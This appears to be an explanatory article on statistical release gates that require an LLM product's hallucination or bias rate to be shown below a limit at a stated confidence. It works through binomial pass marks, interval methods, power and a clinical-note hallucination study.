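# Release gates that require bias and hallucination rates to be shown below a limit at a stated confidence

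## What a confidence-bounded release gate is

A release gate is a rule that a new version of a software product must meet before it can go forward in the release process. Teams that build products on language models often need such rules because they change the model or the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each question), and either change can raise the share of answers that are made up or biased. A confidence-bounded gate lets a new version through only if a test on a sample of cases shows, at a confidence level the team chose beforehand, that this share is below a limit.

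Suppose a company has a support assistant that answers customers' questions from its help pages. The team has rewritten the assistant's prompt and will accept hallucinated answers, roughly those with invented content, in at most 2 percent of cases. It tests the new prompt on 100 questions, and reviewers find one hallucinated answer. The observed rate is 1 percent, half the limit.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a different 100 questions could easily have given a different count. Suppose the new prompt produces hallucinations in exactly 2 percent of cases. If the questions are independent random draws, the chance of finding at most one bad answer is 0.98^100 + 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99, or about 40 percent. A prompt over the limit could also do this well. The chance is 19 percent if it fails 3 percent of the time, and 9 percent if it fails 4 percent of the time, which is twice the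 limit.

The candidate is the version under test, and the baseline is the version now in use. Promotion means moving the candidate to the next stage, usually production. The candidate's true rate, p, is the share of its answers that are faulty across all the use that the test questions represent. Nobody observes p directly. The limit, τ, is the highest true rate the team accepts.

A true rate always applies to a particular set of uses. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports error rates on conversations it chose because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that these rates do not represent average production traffic. A 2 percent limit on such conversations is much harder to meet than a 2 percent limit on ordinary traffic.

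The choice of questions is also only one source of random variation. Fortune (2026) reported that the launch announcement for OpenAI's Astra model first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, which the company then changed. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint (the saved state of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the run. Variation of that size would be larger than a 2 percent limit itself, and a confidence level computed from the number of questions doesn't account for it. The team has to test the same combination of model, prompt and software that it means to ship.

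### The burden of proof

A gate makes a false promotion when it lets through a candidate whose true rate is at or above the limit, and a false block when it holds back a candidate whose true rate is below it. The team caps the probability of a false promotion at a value α, commonly 5 percent, and calls 1 − α the confidence level. A raw-score gate, which only compares the observed rate with the limit, has no such cap. On 100 questions, it would promote a prompt whose true rate is exactly at the 2 percent limit about 40 percent of the time.

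To enforce the cap, the gate starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the candidate is too faulty to ship, meaning that p is at or above τ. The gate promotes the candidate only when the test result would be improbable if that assumption were true. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up the certification of language models this way. It describes the two errors as certifying an unreliable model and needlessly withholding a useful one.

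In practice, the team calculates the probability that a candidate with p exactly equal to τ would do at least as well as this one did. If that probability is α or less, the gate promotes the candidate. Checking the boundary is enough, since a worse candidate would do that well even less often. For 1 hallucination in 100 questions, the probability is 40 percent, far above the 5 percent allowed, so the gate does not promote the new prompt. Even zero hallucinations would not have been enough, because a prompt at the limit gets through 100 questions without one 13 percent of the time. No result on 100 questions can therefore clear a 2 percent limit at 95 percent confidence. Exact tests and sample-size calculations show how many questions are needed.

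Suppose the null hypothesis were reversed, so that the gate presumed the candidate was acceptable and blocked it only when the data rejected "p is at or below 2 percent" at the 5 percent level. On 100 questions, it would take six hallucinations to block a release, so a prompt with five, an observed rate of 5 percent, would ship. Testing less would let more candidates through, and an untested candidate would always pass. When the gate instead presumes the candidate is over the limit, a lack of evidence blocks the release, so a team that wants to ship has a reason to test more.

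The drawback is that a block proves very little. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists among the common errors the belief that a hypothesis is true because a test failed to reject it. The team with 1 hallucination in 100 has learned only that 100 questions were too few to tell whether its new prompt is bad.

### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

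A chance constraint is a requirement that a bad event have at most a stated probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, write it as Prob{F(x, ξ) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − α, where x is a decision, ξ is whatever the decision-maker cannot control, and F ≤ 0 means that the bad event does not happen. For the support assistant, x is the choice of prompt, ξ is the next customer's question and the randomness in the model's wording, and F ≤ 0 means that the answer contains no hallucination. With α set to τ, the constraint requires the probability of a hallucinated answer to be at most τ.

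Since nobody can calculate that probability for a language model, the team has to estimate it from a sample, and sampling brings in a second probability. Nemirovski and Shapiro meet the same problem in optimization. They ask how large a sample must be so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a solution that looks acceptable on the sample really satisfies the constraint. (The letters are a nuisance. Their α is τ here and their δ is α, while Feng and colleagues write α for the limit and ζ for the allowed risk of false certification.)

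The limit τ applies to the fraction of answers that are bad, while α limits how often the test passes a candidate whose rate is at or above τ. Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers a month. A limit of 2 percent allows up to 2,000 hallucinated answers a month, even when the gate works as intended. An α of 5 percent means that if the team kept submitting candidates at or above the limit, each tested with fresh questions, on average no more than one in twenty would pass. Cutting α to 1 percent would make those candidates less likely to pass, but it wouldn't lower the 2,000 allowed, and it would make false blocks more common if the number of questions stayed the same.

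The constraint also applies to an average. A prompt can meet a 2 percent limit overall and still fail half the time on a topic that makes up 3 percent of the traffic, because that topic adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate. In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Mohandas (2026) applies the constraint to each input instead, with a system that declines to answer when it cannot certify the risk. This is more a control on a running system than a release gate, though it starts from the same definition.

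### What "95 percent confident" means

"95 percent confidence" describes the procedure, which leads to promotion in at most 5 percent of samples if the true rate is at or above the limit. The gate can also be expressed with an upper confidence bound, a value computed from the sample that falls below the true rate in at most a share α of samples. The gate promotes when this bound is under the limit. For 1 hallucination in 100, the 95 percent upper bound is about 4.7 percent, so the new prompt fails because the bound is not under the limit.

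The 95 percent describes how often the method gives a bound above the true rate, which is known before any data come in. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls it the "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" to read this as a 95 percent probability that one particular candidate's true rate is under 4.7 percent. The bound of 4.7 percent either is above the true rate or is not, and giving a probability for that would require a further assumption, called a prior distribution, about which true rates were plausible before the test. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, the misreading is widespread even among people with long experience and considerable education, so a release team should probably expect it in its own meetings.

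The confidence level also does not give the share of promoted versions that are truly below the limit. Greenland and colleagues point out that when the null hypothesis is true, every rejection of it is a mistake. If all of a team's candidates are over the limit, the team will promote few of them, but every promotion will be a mistake.

The 95 percent confidence level holds only if the calculation's assumptions do. The test questions must be drawn at random from the use in question, and nobody may have rerun the test until it gave a good result. Greenland and colleagues regard such unstated conditions as part of the statistical model, and a small probability can result from violating one of them as easily as from a good candidate.

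### What counts as a fault

A release gate of this kind works only if the team can decide whether each answer is faulty, which is harder than it sounds for hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

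The word thus covers two faults, content that the source does not support and content that is false. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, includes both in its definition. A support assistant's answer can have the second fault without the first when a help page is out of date. If the page still lists refunds within 14 days but the company now takes 30, the answer "14 days" matches the source but is false. Liu and colleagues propose stating beforehand what determines whether a claim is true, what information the model can access, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard.

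The gate also needs a rule for counting claims that nobody can check. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, counts information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable" as hallucination. Liu and colleagues would instead mark a claim that cannot be evaluated as unknown. If the assistant produces many such claims, the choice between these rules could by itself move its hallucination rate across a 2 percent limit.

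A limit on bias can apply to either of two quantities. One is the rate of biased answers, such as those that rest on a stereotype, and the statistics are then the same as for hallucination. The other is the group gap, the difference in some rate between two groups of people. For example, if the assistant wrongly refuses a refund to 1 percent of customers who write in English and 3 percent of those who write in Spanish, the gap is 2 percentage points. A reviewer reading the refusals one at a time might see no bias in any of them, because the fault appears only when the two rates are compared. Both true rates are unknown, so an estimate of the gap has sampling error from each.

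The rate also depends on whether a team counts faulty claims, faulty answers or faulty conversations. If each answer makes eight claims, and each claim independently has a 1 percent chance of being false, nearly 8 percent of answers contain a false claim. If 2 percent of answers are hallucinated and each conversation has five answers, nearly 10 percent of conversations contain a hallucination. The increase is smaller when errors cluster in the same answers or conversations.

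Changing the unit can even change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the company's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gives two rates for each of several models of that time:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
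| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o when errors are measured by claim, but worse when they are measured by response. A raw-score gate with a limit of 12.8 percent of claims would have promoted o3 and blocked GPT-4o, while a limit of 21 percent of responses would have done the opposite. The second column counts only major errors, so the two measures differ in severity as well as unit. A limit of "2 percent hallucinations" means little until the team specifies the unit and how severe an error must be to count.

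### Origins

The statistics come from factory inspection and are about a century old. H. F. Dodge and H. G. Romig worked on inspection for the Bell telephone system, where manufactured parts arrived in lots and checking every piece often cost too much. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) describes a procedure in which the inspector examines a random sample and accepts the lot if the number of defects stays within a set allowance. The paper defines the Consumer's Risk as the probability of passing a lot whose quality is exactly at the tolerance. Here, the tolerance is τ and the Consumer's Risk is α.

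Their worked example has lots of 1,000 pieces, a tolerance of 5 percent defective and a risk of 10 percent. The inspector examines 130 pieces and accepts the lot if no more than 3 are defective. The highest observed rate that passes is therefore 2.3 percent, less than half the tolerance. The difference is an allowance for sampling error, which a raw-score gate omits.

Dodge and Romig also saw that a buyer would prefer a promise that only a small share of delivered lots will be bad. That share depends on how often the producer submits bad lots as well as how often the inspector passes them. They had no dependable knowledge of how often producers submit bad lots, so they bounded only the chance that the inspector passes one. A release gate likewise bounds only the chance that a bad model passes, because there is no dependable knowledge of how often bad models are submitted.

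Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), which dates the idea of Consumer's Risk to 1924, also names the opposite error. It defines the Producer's Risk as the chance that a lot of the usual quality fails on its sample. It compares several plans for lots of 1,000 with a 3 percent tolerance, all with a 10 percent Consumer's Risk, when the usual product is 0.45 percent defective. A sample of 75 with no defects allowed rejects 28.7 percent of ordinary lots, while a sample of 170 with two allowed rejects 4.2 percent. Since the Consumer's Risk is the same, the only benefit of the extra inspection is that fewer good lots are rejected. Similarly, a software team that adds test questions at a fixed α mostly reduces its chance of blocking a good release.

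When a lot failed, factory inspectors could check every remaining piece and replace the bad ones. A team with a blocked candidate model can't do the same, because a language model's future answers don't exist yet. The team can only test the model further or change it.

Chance constraints came later and had a separate origin. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) dealt with scheduling heating-oil production when weather and demand are uncertain. A plan that met every conceivable demand could be ruinously expensive, so the approach that grew out of this work lets a plan fail with a small, stated probability. Charnes and Cooper published it in general form as *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), and their 1963 paper, *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, described it as permitting violations "up to specified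 probability limits".

Checking such a constraint from samples can require a great many of them when the same samples are also used to find the best plan. In an example from Nemirovski and Shapiro with 200 adjustable quantities, a permitted violation probability of 1 percent and 99 percent confidence, one general formula requires 285,063 samples. A gate that tests a single fixed candidate needs far fewer, and a few hundred test cases can be enough for a 2 percent limit.

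## A worked gate for a support assistant with a 2 percent hallucination limit

The support assistant's team wants a rule that a script can apply before each release, with τ at 2 percent and α at 5 percent. The team still has to choose n, the number of answers to test, and c, the number of faults to allow among them.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the team samples real customer questions at random, runs the candidate once on each, and has reviewers who never misjudge an answer. We also treat the answers as independent, although real faults often cluster in the same topics or documents. The number of faults in the sample then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

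### The exact binomial rule

If the candidate's true rate is p, the chance of exactly k faults in n answers is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n. Adding up these chances for k from 0 to c gives the probability that the gate promotes the candidate. As before, it is enough to check a candidate exactly at the limit, so the team needs n and c to satisfy a single inequality:

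Σ (k = 0 to c) C(n, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(n − k) ≤ 0.05

With no faults allowed, only the first term remains, and the condition is 0.98^n ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3, so the team needs 149 answers. With 148, a candidate at the limit would pass 5.03 percent of the time, just over the 5 percent allowed.

Allowing one fault adds a second term, n × 0.02 × 0.98^(n − 1). The sum is 5.03 percent at 235 answers and 4.94 percent at 236. Larger allowances work the same way, and a spreadsheet's cumulative binomial function does the sums:

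| Faults allowed | Fewest answers | Highest observed rate that passes | Chance of promotion at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0% | 4.93% |
| 1 | 236 | 0.42% | 4.94% |
| 2 | 313 | 0.64% | 4.97% |
| 3 | 386 | 0.78% | 4.95% |
| 12 | 969 | 1.24% | 4.97% |

The rule of three is a well-known shortcut for the first row. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, n fault-free answers in a row put the true rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to data collection for language-model agents. If an agent's developers accept that 2 percent of future conversations will reach a decision that is new to the system, they can stop collecting data after 150 conversations in a row without a new decision. The paper notes that the rule assumes n is fixed in advance.

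Suppose the team plans to test 149 answers, finds one fault, and then tests 87 more in the hope of meeting the second row of the table. This gives a candidate at the 2 percent limit a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of promotion from 4.9 to 7.5 percent.

A zero-fault rule also means little without a sample size. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, describes a similar assistant that answers employees' policy questions, and gives "Zero critical safety failures in release suite" as a typical safety gate. Liang also warns that a suite without failures does not prove that the failure probability is zero. A pass on a short suite is weak evidence, because a candidate with a true fault rate of 2 percent has a 67 percent chance of answering 20 questions without a fault.

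### The same rule as an upper bound

Many teams prefer to see a bound rather than a pass mark. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound is the highest true rate at which the probability of seeing the observed number of faults or fewer is at least α. For zero faults in n answers, the bound is 1 − α^(1/n), which gives 1.99 percent for 149 answers. For x faults, it is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which most statistics libraries can compute. Promoting when the bound is at most 2 percent gives the same pass marks as the table.

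*RubricWorld* (2026) uses this bound to decide whether to accept edits to the rubrics that language-model graders follow. It accepts an edit only if the upper bound on the rate of new errors is within a tolerance and the lower bound on the rate of repaired errors is high enough. The paper uses the beta distribution only to compute the bound, not to express a prior belief about the edits.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that the computed bound falls below the true rate in at most a fraction α of samples. By the bound's definition, this happens only when the observed count is so low that, at the true rate, the probability of a count that low or lower is under α. Such counts occur in at most a fraction α of samples. The proof needs no large-sample approximation and works for any n.

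A lower bound lets the team distinguish a candidate that has been shown to exceed the limit from one that needs more testing. With 149 answers, the gate promotes the candidate if there are no faults. Seven or more faults would show at 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 2 percent, while one to six would not establish whether it is above or below the limit. The gate blocks the candidate if there are any faults, but the team should probably fix the prompt after seven, whereas after one it may only need a larger test. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026), which deals with a small model whose proposals must pass an outside check before release, sets a three-outcome rule in advance that uses both exact bounds.

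Undecided results are common even for strong models. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests whether language models correctly answer at least 95 percent of items on current Australian clinical policy. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 correctly, or 92.7 percent, with an interval from 87.1 to 96.0 percent. Since the interval contains 95 percent, the result is undecided. If the model kept scoring 92.7 percent, it would take about 350 items to show that it falls short of 95 percent.

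A promotion gate relies on the exact upper bound, which is informative even when a sample contains no faults. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the exact lower bound is zero when a sample contains no harmful outputs, and that getting a higher one can take an enormous sample. This is a problem for anyone trying to show that a model is dangerous, but it matters little for a gate.

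### Other tests on the same data

The exact test is one of several in use, and the others can reach a different verdict on the same answers. Here are their 95 percent upper bounds for two samples that narrowly fail the exact test, along with the number of fault-free answers each needs to clear a 2 percent limit:

| Method | Bound for 0 faults in 140 | Bound for 12 faults in 960 | Fault-free answers needed |
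|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 2.12% | 2.02% | 149 |
| Wilson | 1.90% | 1.99% | 133 |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 1.84% | 1 |
| Hoeffding | 10.3% | 5.2% | 3,745 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.10% | 2.02% | 148 |

The normal approximation takes the observed rate r and adds 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). With zero faults, both r and the standard error are 0, so the upper bound is 0 even after a single correct answer. The bound is also too low with one fault, so a candidate with one fault in 132 answers passes. A gate that used this formula on 132 answers would promote a candidate whose true rate is at the limit 26 percent of the time.

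Wilson's method fixes most of this by computing the standard error from the rate under test, here 2 percent, instead of the observed rate. The gate promotes a candidate when its observed rate is at least 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98/n) below 2 percent. The standard error is no longer zero when there are no faults, but the method still uses a bell curve, which fits badly when the expected number of faults is small. The smallest sample that passes with zero faults is 133 answers, and a gate with that rule promotes a candidate whose true rate is 2 percent 6.8 percent of the time. With 12 faults, the smallest passing sample is 957 answers, and the figure is 5.5 percent.

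Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, is far too conservative. Its bound is r + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), so with zero faults the team needs n ≥ ln 20 / (2 × 0.02²), or 3,745 answers. It requires so many because it allows for the largest variance a score between 0 and 1 can have, 0.25. Yes-or-no faults at a rate of 2 percent have a variance of 0.0196, about a thirteenth of that.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) addresses this need for many labelled examples in a system that tests each new version of a machine-learning model. Under the basic Hoeffding bound, estimating accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99 percent reliability requires more than 46,000 labelled examples. Much of the paper is about ways to reduce that number.

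Hoeffding is still the right choice when the score isn't yes or no, for instance if the team grades each answer by the share of its claims that the help pages support. The exact binomial test does not apply to such scores. Hoeffding's closed formula is also faster to compute than the exact bound. This helps *COIN* (2025), a method that lets a model answer only when it is sufficiently sure, because it computes a bound at many uncertainty thresholds. A release gate computes only one bound per candidate, so the fraction of a second saved does not justify labeling the thousands of extra answers that Hoeffding requires.

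The Bayesian method starts from a prior distribution over possible true rates and updates it with the data. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, the updated distribution after x faults in n answers is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + x and 1 + n − x. The gate promotes the assistant when this distribution puts at most 5 percent probability on rates above 2 percent. With this prior, the calculation matches the exact test with one extra fault-free answer in the sample, so the gate allows 0 faults in 148 answers, 1 in 235 and 2 in 312.

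Other priors can greatly change the number of fault-free answers needed to pass. With the Jeffreys prior, a common default that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent, a candidate needs only about 95, and a candidate at the limit would pass 15 percent of the time. If the team instead used a beta prior with parameters 1 and 99, which has a mean of 1 percent, a candidate would need just 50, and a candidate at the limit would pass 36 percent of the time.

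The Bayesian calculation is still correct, but it has a different purpose, which is to estimate how likely this particular candidate is to be over the limit, given the data and what the team believed beforehand. A team with a good record of how earlier prompts turned out may well want that estimate. But using it means losing the fixed cap on false promotions, and whoever chooses the prior can make the gate easier to pass. The exact test is safer if a developer who wants to ship would also pick the prior.

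### The dispute over the normal approximation

The normal approximation is popular because it is simple and works well on large benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing standard errors from the Central Limit Theorem, the result that the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. A 95 percent interval is then the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Miller says the theorem applies to evaluations with many questions. This was an improvement because published evaluations seldom had error bars at the time.

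Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) object that many evaluations are now small. A benchmark may have only tens or hundreds of questions because carefully labelled specialist questions are expensive. They simulated models whose true accuracy was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, and tested them on 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some intervals had zero width and others extended below 0 or above 100 percent.

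They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and find the exact interval wider than necessary. They also concede that the normal approximation is usually adequate when its assumptions hold. They say they chose the phrase "fewer than a few hundred datapoints" in the paper's title to avoid implying a fixed cutoff.

Later simulations mostly support them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tried 12 true pass rates from 2 to 98 percent on small samples. The normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 69 percent of the time with 15 items and 91 percent with 100. The other two methods compare as follows:

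| Interval (nominal 95%) | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any setting | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 82.6% | 16.6% | 0.182 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 0.209 |
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% | 0.230 |

Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals too. That's sensible advice for a dashboard or a paper, since they are about a tenth narrower than the exact ones and their average coverage is on target. But a gate has to keep false promotions at or below 5 percent for the specific candidate being tested, and good average coverage over many true rates doesn't guarantee that. The lowest coverage matters more here, and in these simulations only the exact method kept it at 95 percent.

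The complaint that the exact method is too cautious is also weaker when the team can choose its sample size. With 200 answers, the exact rule still allows no faults, and a candidate with a true hallucination rate of 2 percent passes only 1.8 percent of the time, well below the permitted 5 percent. With 149, 236 or 313 answers, the same candidate passes nearly 5 percent of the time.

There is some evidence that the choice of method matters less than this dispute suggests. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) compares four intervals, including the normal approximation, Wilson and exact, by their width relative to the rate they estimate. By that measure, they perform somewhat similarly for a given sample size and confidence level. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute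 of Standards and Technology, argue for explicit statistical models of benchmark results, which can also estimate how hard each question is. Such a model could help a team understand its failures, but it wouldn't change the pass mark for this simple gate.

When the limit is near zero, "a few hundred" answers are far too few for the normal approximation. Its accuracy depends on the number of faults expected at the limit, and 2 percent of 300 is only 6. On 149 answers, a gate based on the approximation allows one fault and promotes a candidate at the limit 20 percent of the time. On 969 answers, it allows 13 faults, one more than the exact rule, and still promotes such a candidate 8.3 percent of the time. At 5,000 answers, that rate is a little under 6 percent, so the choice between the approximation and the exact rule hardly matters.

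### Good candidates that the gate blocks

The exact rule with 149 answers meets its 5 percent cap, but it often blocks good candidates. A prompt that hallucinates 1 percent of the time, half the limit, has a 0.99^149, or 22 percent, chance of producing 149 answers without a hallucination, so the gate would block it almost four times in five. To pass 80 percent of the time, a prompt would need a true rate of 0.15 percent, or about one hallucination in 670 answers.

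Testing more answers lets the team tolerate a few faults without raising α. The next table gives the probability of promotion for three exact rules and for a raw-score gate on 100 answers. The raw-score gate passes any observed rate of 2 percent or less, so it allows up to two faults.

| True rate | Raw score: at most 2 in 100 | Exact: 0 in 149 | Exact: at most 2 in 313 | Exact: at most 12 in 969 |
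|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98.6% | 47.4% | 79.3% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 92.1% | 22.4% | 39.3% | 82.1% |
| 1.5% | 81.0% | 10.5% | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| 2% (the limit) | 67.7% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3% | 42.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 23.2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The raw-score gate readily promotes both good and bad candidates. It promotes a prompt exactly at the limit two times in three, and one at twice the limit 23 percent of the time. (The lower figures given earlier, 40 and 9 percent, were for a gate that allowed at most one fault in 100.) The exact rules all have about the same 5 percent chance of promoting a candidate at the 2 percent limit, but they differ in how sharply they separate candidates on either side of it.

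Power is the probability that the gate promotes a candidate with a given acceptable true rate, and teams often aim for 80 percent. If the true rate is 1 percent, a gate that allows at most 11 faults in 907 answers has 79.7 percent power. The smallest sample that reaches 80 percent is 969 answers with at most 12 faults, so the team should plan on roughly 1,000 answers.

The number of answers the team needs depends heavily on how far the candidate's true rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, 386 answers are enough for 80 percent power. At 1.5 percent, the team needs about 4,300 because the rate is only half a percentage point below the limit. The team therefore needs a rough estimate of the candidate's rate before it labels the final test set, perhaps from a small trial whose answers it keeps out of that set. If the trial suggests a rate near 1.5 percent, improving the prompt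 may well be cheaper than labelling thousands of answers.

### How many promoted versions are bad

The cap α applies to the chance that a bad candidate passes, so it does not limit the share of promoted versions that are bad. That share also depends on what fraction of candidates are bad and how often good ones pass.

Suppose the team submits 1,000 candidates, each tested on a fresh sample of 149 answers with no faults allowed. Half are good, with a true rate of 1 percent, and half are bad, with a true rate at the 2 percent limit. The gate promotes about 112 of the 500 good candidates and 25 of the 500 bad ones. So 25 of the 137 promoted versions, or 18 percent, are bad, even though the gate passes only 4.9 percent of bad candidates.

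If 900 of 1,000 candidates are bad, the gate promotes about 44 of them and 22 of the 100 good ones, so two thirds of the promoted versions are bad. In general, the share of promoted versions that are bad is bB / (bB + (1 − b)G), where b is the share of candidates that are bad, B is the probability that the gate promotes a bad candidate, and G is the probability that it promotes a good one.

The result also depends on how bad the bad candidates are. This table keeps the good ones at 1 percent and varies the rest:

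| Gate | Half bad, at 2% | Nine tenths bad, at 2% | Half bad, at 4% | Nine tenths bad, at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score: at most 2 in 100 | 42% | 87% | 20% | 69% |
| Exact: 0 in 149 | 18% | 66% | 1% | 8% |
| Exact: at most 12 in 969 | 6% | 35% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Candidates exactly at the limit are the worst case for the gate, but customers would barely notice the difference between 1.9 and 2 percent. Even the small exact gate does well against candidates at twice the limit, unless nearly everything the team submits is bad. The raw-score gate does poorly against them. When 90 percent of candidates hallucinate at a 4 percent rate, so do more than two thirds of those it promotes.

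Lowering α reduces the share of bad versions among those promoted, but it also makes good candidates less likely to pass. At α = 1 percent, the zero-fault rule needs 228 answers, and good candidates pass only 10 percent of the time. When nine tenths of candidates are bad and at the limit, the share of bad versions falls from 66 to 47 percent. The rule with 969 answers brings it down to 35 percent while keeping α at 5 percent, because it promotes far more of the good candidates.

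The acceptable share depends on how much harm a bad release would do. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives a rule from the prior odds that a model is unsafe and the harm from deploying an unsafe model relative to that from a needless delay. If a bad release would do L times as much harm as a needless delay, the team should deploy only when the odds that the version is bad are at most 1 to L.

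If half the support assistant's candidate prompts are bad, with hallucination rates at the 2 percent limit, the odds that a prompt with 149 fault-free answers is bad are about 1 to 4.5. Promoting it then makes sense only if a bad release does less than about 4.5 times as much harm as a delay. If nine tenths are bad, the odds rise to about 2 to 1, and a bad release would have to do no more than half as much harm as a delay. If half are bad but at 4 percent, a passing prompt is worth shipping even when a bad release does up to 98 times as much harm. Besides n, c and α, this calculation requires an estimate of how many of the team's candidates are bad and by how much. The team's record of earlier versions is probably the best source for that estimate.

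## Hallucinations in clinical notes, counted by doctors

The support assistant's gate relied on the assumptions that answers were independent and that reviewers never made mistakes. Real evaluations seldom meet either assumption, and a study of medical notes is detailed enough to show how much this matters. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write clinical notes from consultation transcripts, and doctors checked the notes sentence by sentence. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which has its own note-writing product.

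The study included 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, which produced 450 notes. Most of the transcripts came from PriMock, a public set of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors from a pool of 50 reviewed each note. They counted a note sentence as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant transcript sentence as an omission if the note left it out. An error was major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise minor. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

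| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omission | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

The two rates have different denominators, so they aren't directly comparable. Asgari and colleagues stress that 44 percent of hallucinations were major, against 17 percent of omissions, and conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of a single error, but the notes had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination, so a gate that counted only hallucinations would miss most of the major errors.

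The 1.47 percent is also not the hallucination rate of any version a team could ship. The 450 notes include some that clinicians wrote for comparison and some that the model produced by revising deliberately bad notes. One failed experiment accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

### Which changes helped

Each experiment tried a different prompt or workflow. These four show the range, with counts for 25 notes each:

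| Version | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 3: structured prompt | 4 | 5 | 24 | 114 |
| Experiment 8: new template and style rules | 1 | 7 | 10 | 74 |
| Experiment 5: extract facts first, then write | 25 | 29 | 47 | 188 |
| Experiment 11: fixed data format, revised prompt | 2 | 1 | 0 | 54 |

The prompt in experiment 3 warned the model that every decision was "life or death". Experiment 8's prompt dropped that warning and asked for a standard medical note format. It also told the model to record important negative findings, list medicines in a fixed order and write "unknown" where information was missing. The authors aimed to change one thing at a time, but this step changed several, so nobody can tell which instruction helped.

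In Experiment 5, the model broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note, and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25. Experiment 11 was the last of four attempts at notes in a fixed data format for electronic records. Between the first attempt and the last, major omissions fell from 61 to 0 and total hallucinations from 4 to 3.

The authors judged each version by comparing its error counts with those of an earlier version on the same consultations. They also rated the risk of major errors by how likely and how harmful they were. Because experiment 5's error counts had risen so much, they rejected it before rating its risk.

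That rejection was sound. If the prompts in experiments 3 and 5 were equally prone to major hallucinations, and the errors were independent, the chance of experiment 5 having at least 25 of the 29 would be about 1 in 19,000. The improvement from experiment 3 to experiment 8 is much less certain. With equally good prompts, experiment 3 would have at least four of the five major hallucinations 19 percent of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is better evidence, because a split at least that lopsided would have about a 1 percent chance on the same assumptions. Experiments 8 and 11, which the paper calls its two best, had one and two major hallucinations, too few to rank them. The best of 18 versions also tends to look better than it is, so its results need a separate correction.

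### Sentences from the same note

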